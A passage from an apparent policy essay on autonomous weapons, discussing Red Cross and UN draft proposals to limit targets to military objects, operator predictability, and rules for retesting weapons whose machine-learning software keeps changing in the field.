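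Target limits also reduce what an operator has to predict. The Red Cross wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is likely to remain a military target throughout the weapon's flight. Other objects are legitimate targets only because of how people are using them at the time. A civilian bus, for example, may carry soldiers and then go back to carrying passengers, so an operator who sends a weapon after it has to predict how people will use it. The December draft included a restriction to military objects, but it was gone by the time the Red Cross commented on the July version.

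The usual objection to strict limits is that they take away much of a weapon's military value. An army may want an autonomous weapon precisely because it can search a large area where nobody knows what is there. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said countries should decide for themselves which forms of human control to use.

The argument for limits also depends on the operator knowing the place. In the example, the 2 per cent figure is correct only if about 20 civilian vehicles use the road each hour, and a column of refugees would make it badly wrong. Choosing sensible limits requires some knowledge of the weapon too. A commander who doesn't know that dust interferes with the weapon's sensor has no reason to keep it on the ground on a dusty day. Limits cap the damage from a wrong prediction, but they do little to help the operator predict what the weapon will do next.

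### Weapons that keep learning in the field

Training and certification are based on a weapon as it was on a certain date. If the weapon keeps learning from what it encounters, its crew's mental model and its test results can both go out of date without anyone making a mistake.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the American directive requires a weapon to be tested again if the way it operates changes, including through machine learning. The AI Act is more permissive about civilian systems that keep learning. They do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider described in advance and included in the original one.

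The December UN draft would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its own "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This clearly covers a weapon that extends its own search area, but it may not cover one that keeps the same target list while gradually changing what it classifies as a tank. A separate passage called for legal reviews of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets, which might cover this second weapon if learning counts as a modification.

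The United States wanted a narrower rule that required another review only if a modification could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change the circumstances in which people could lawfully use it. This had the reasonable aim of sparing armies a new legal review after every minor improvement. But even an improvement can mislead an operator if it changes which cases the system gets wrong, as in the updates that Bansal and his colleagues studied. A lawyer might correctly see no new legal question in such an update even though the crew would be checking the wrong targets.

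Testing the weapon again can show that the new version is accurate enough, but the crew also needs to know which mistakes have changed. If one launcher learned in a desert and another in a city, each might need its own warnings, and an experienced operator who moved from one to the other could be overconfident.

Some of an operator's knowledge remains accurate even when a system learns in the field. A drone that learns to recognise vehicles differently still has the same fuel capacity, and the same self-destruct timer if the software cannot change it. The case against learning in the field is therefore strongest for the functions that identify and choose targets, where an operator's knowledge of past errors is most valuable and most likely to become outdated.

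Armies could let weapons collect data in the field but retrain their software at a base. Engineers would test the new version, compare its errors with those of the old one, and give every unit the same software with a short note on what had changed. The weapons would adapt more slowly, perhaps over days or weeks, and an enemy who found a new way to fool them would have that long to use it.
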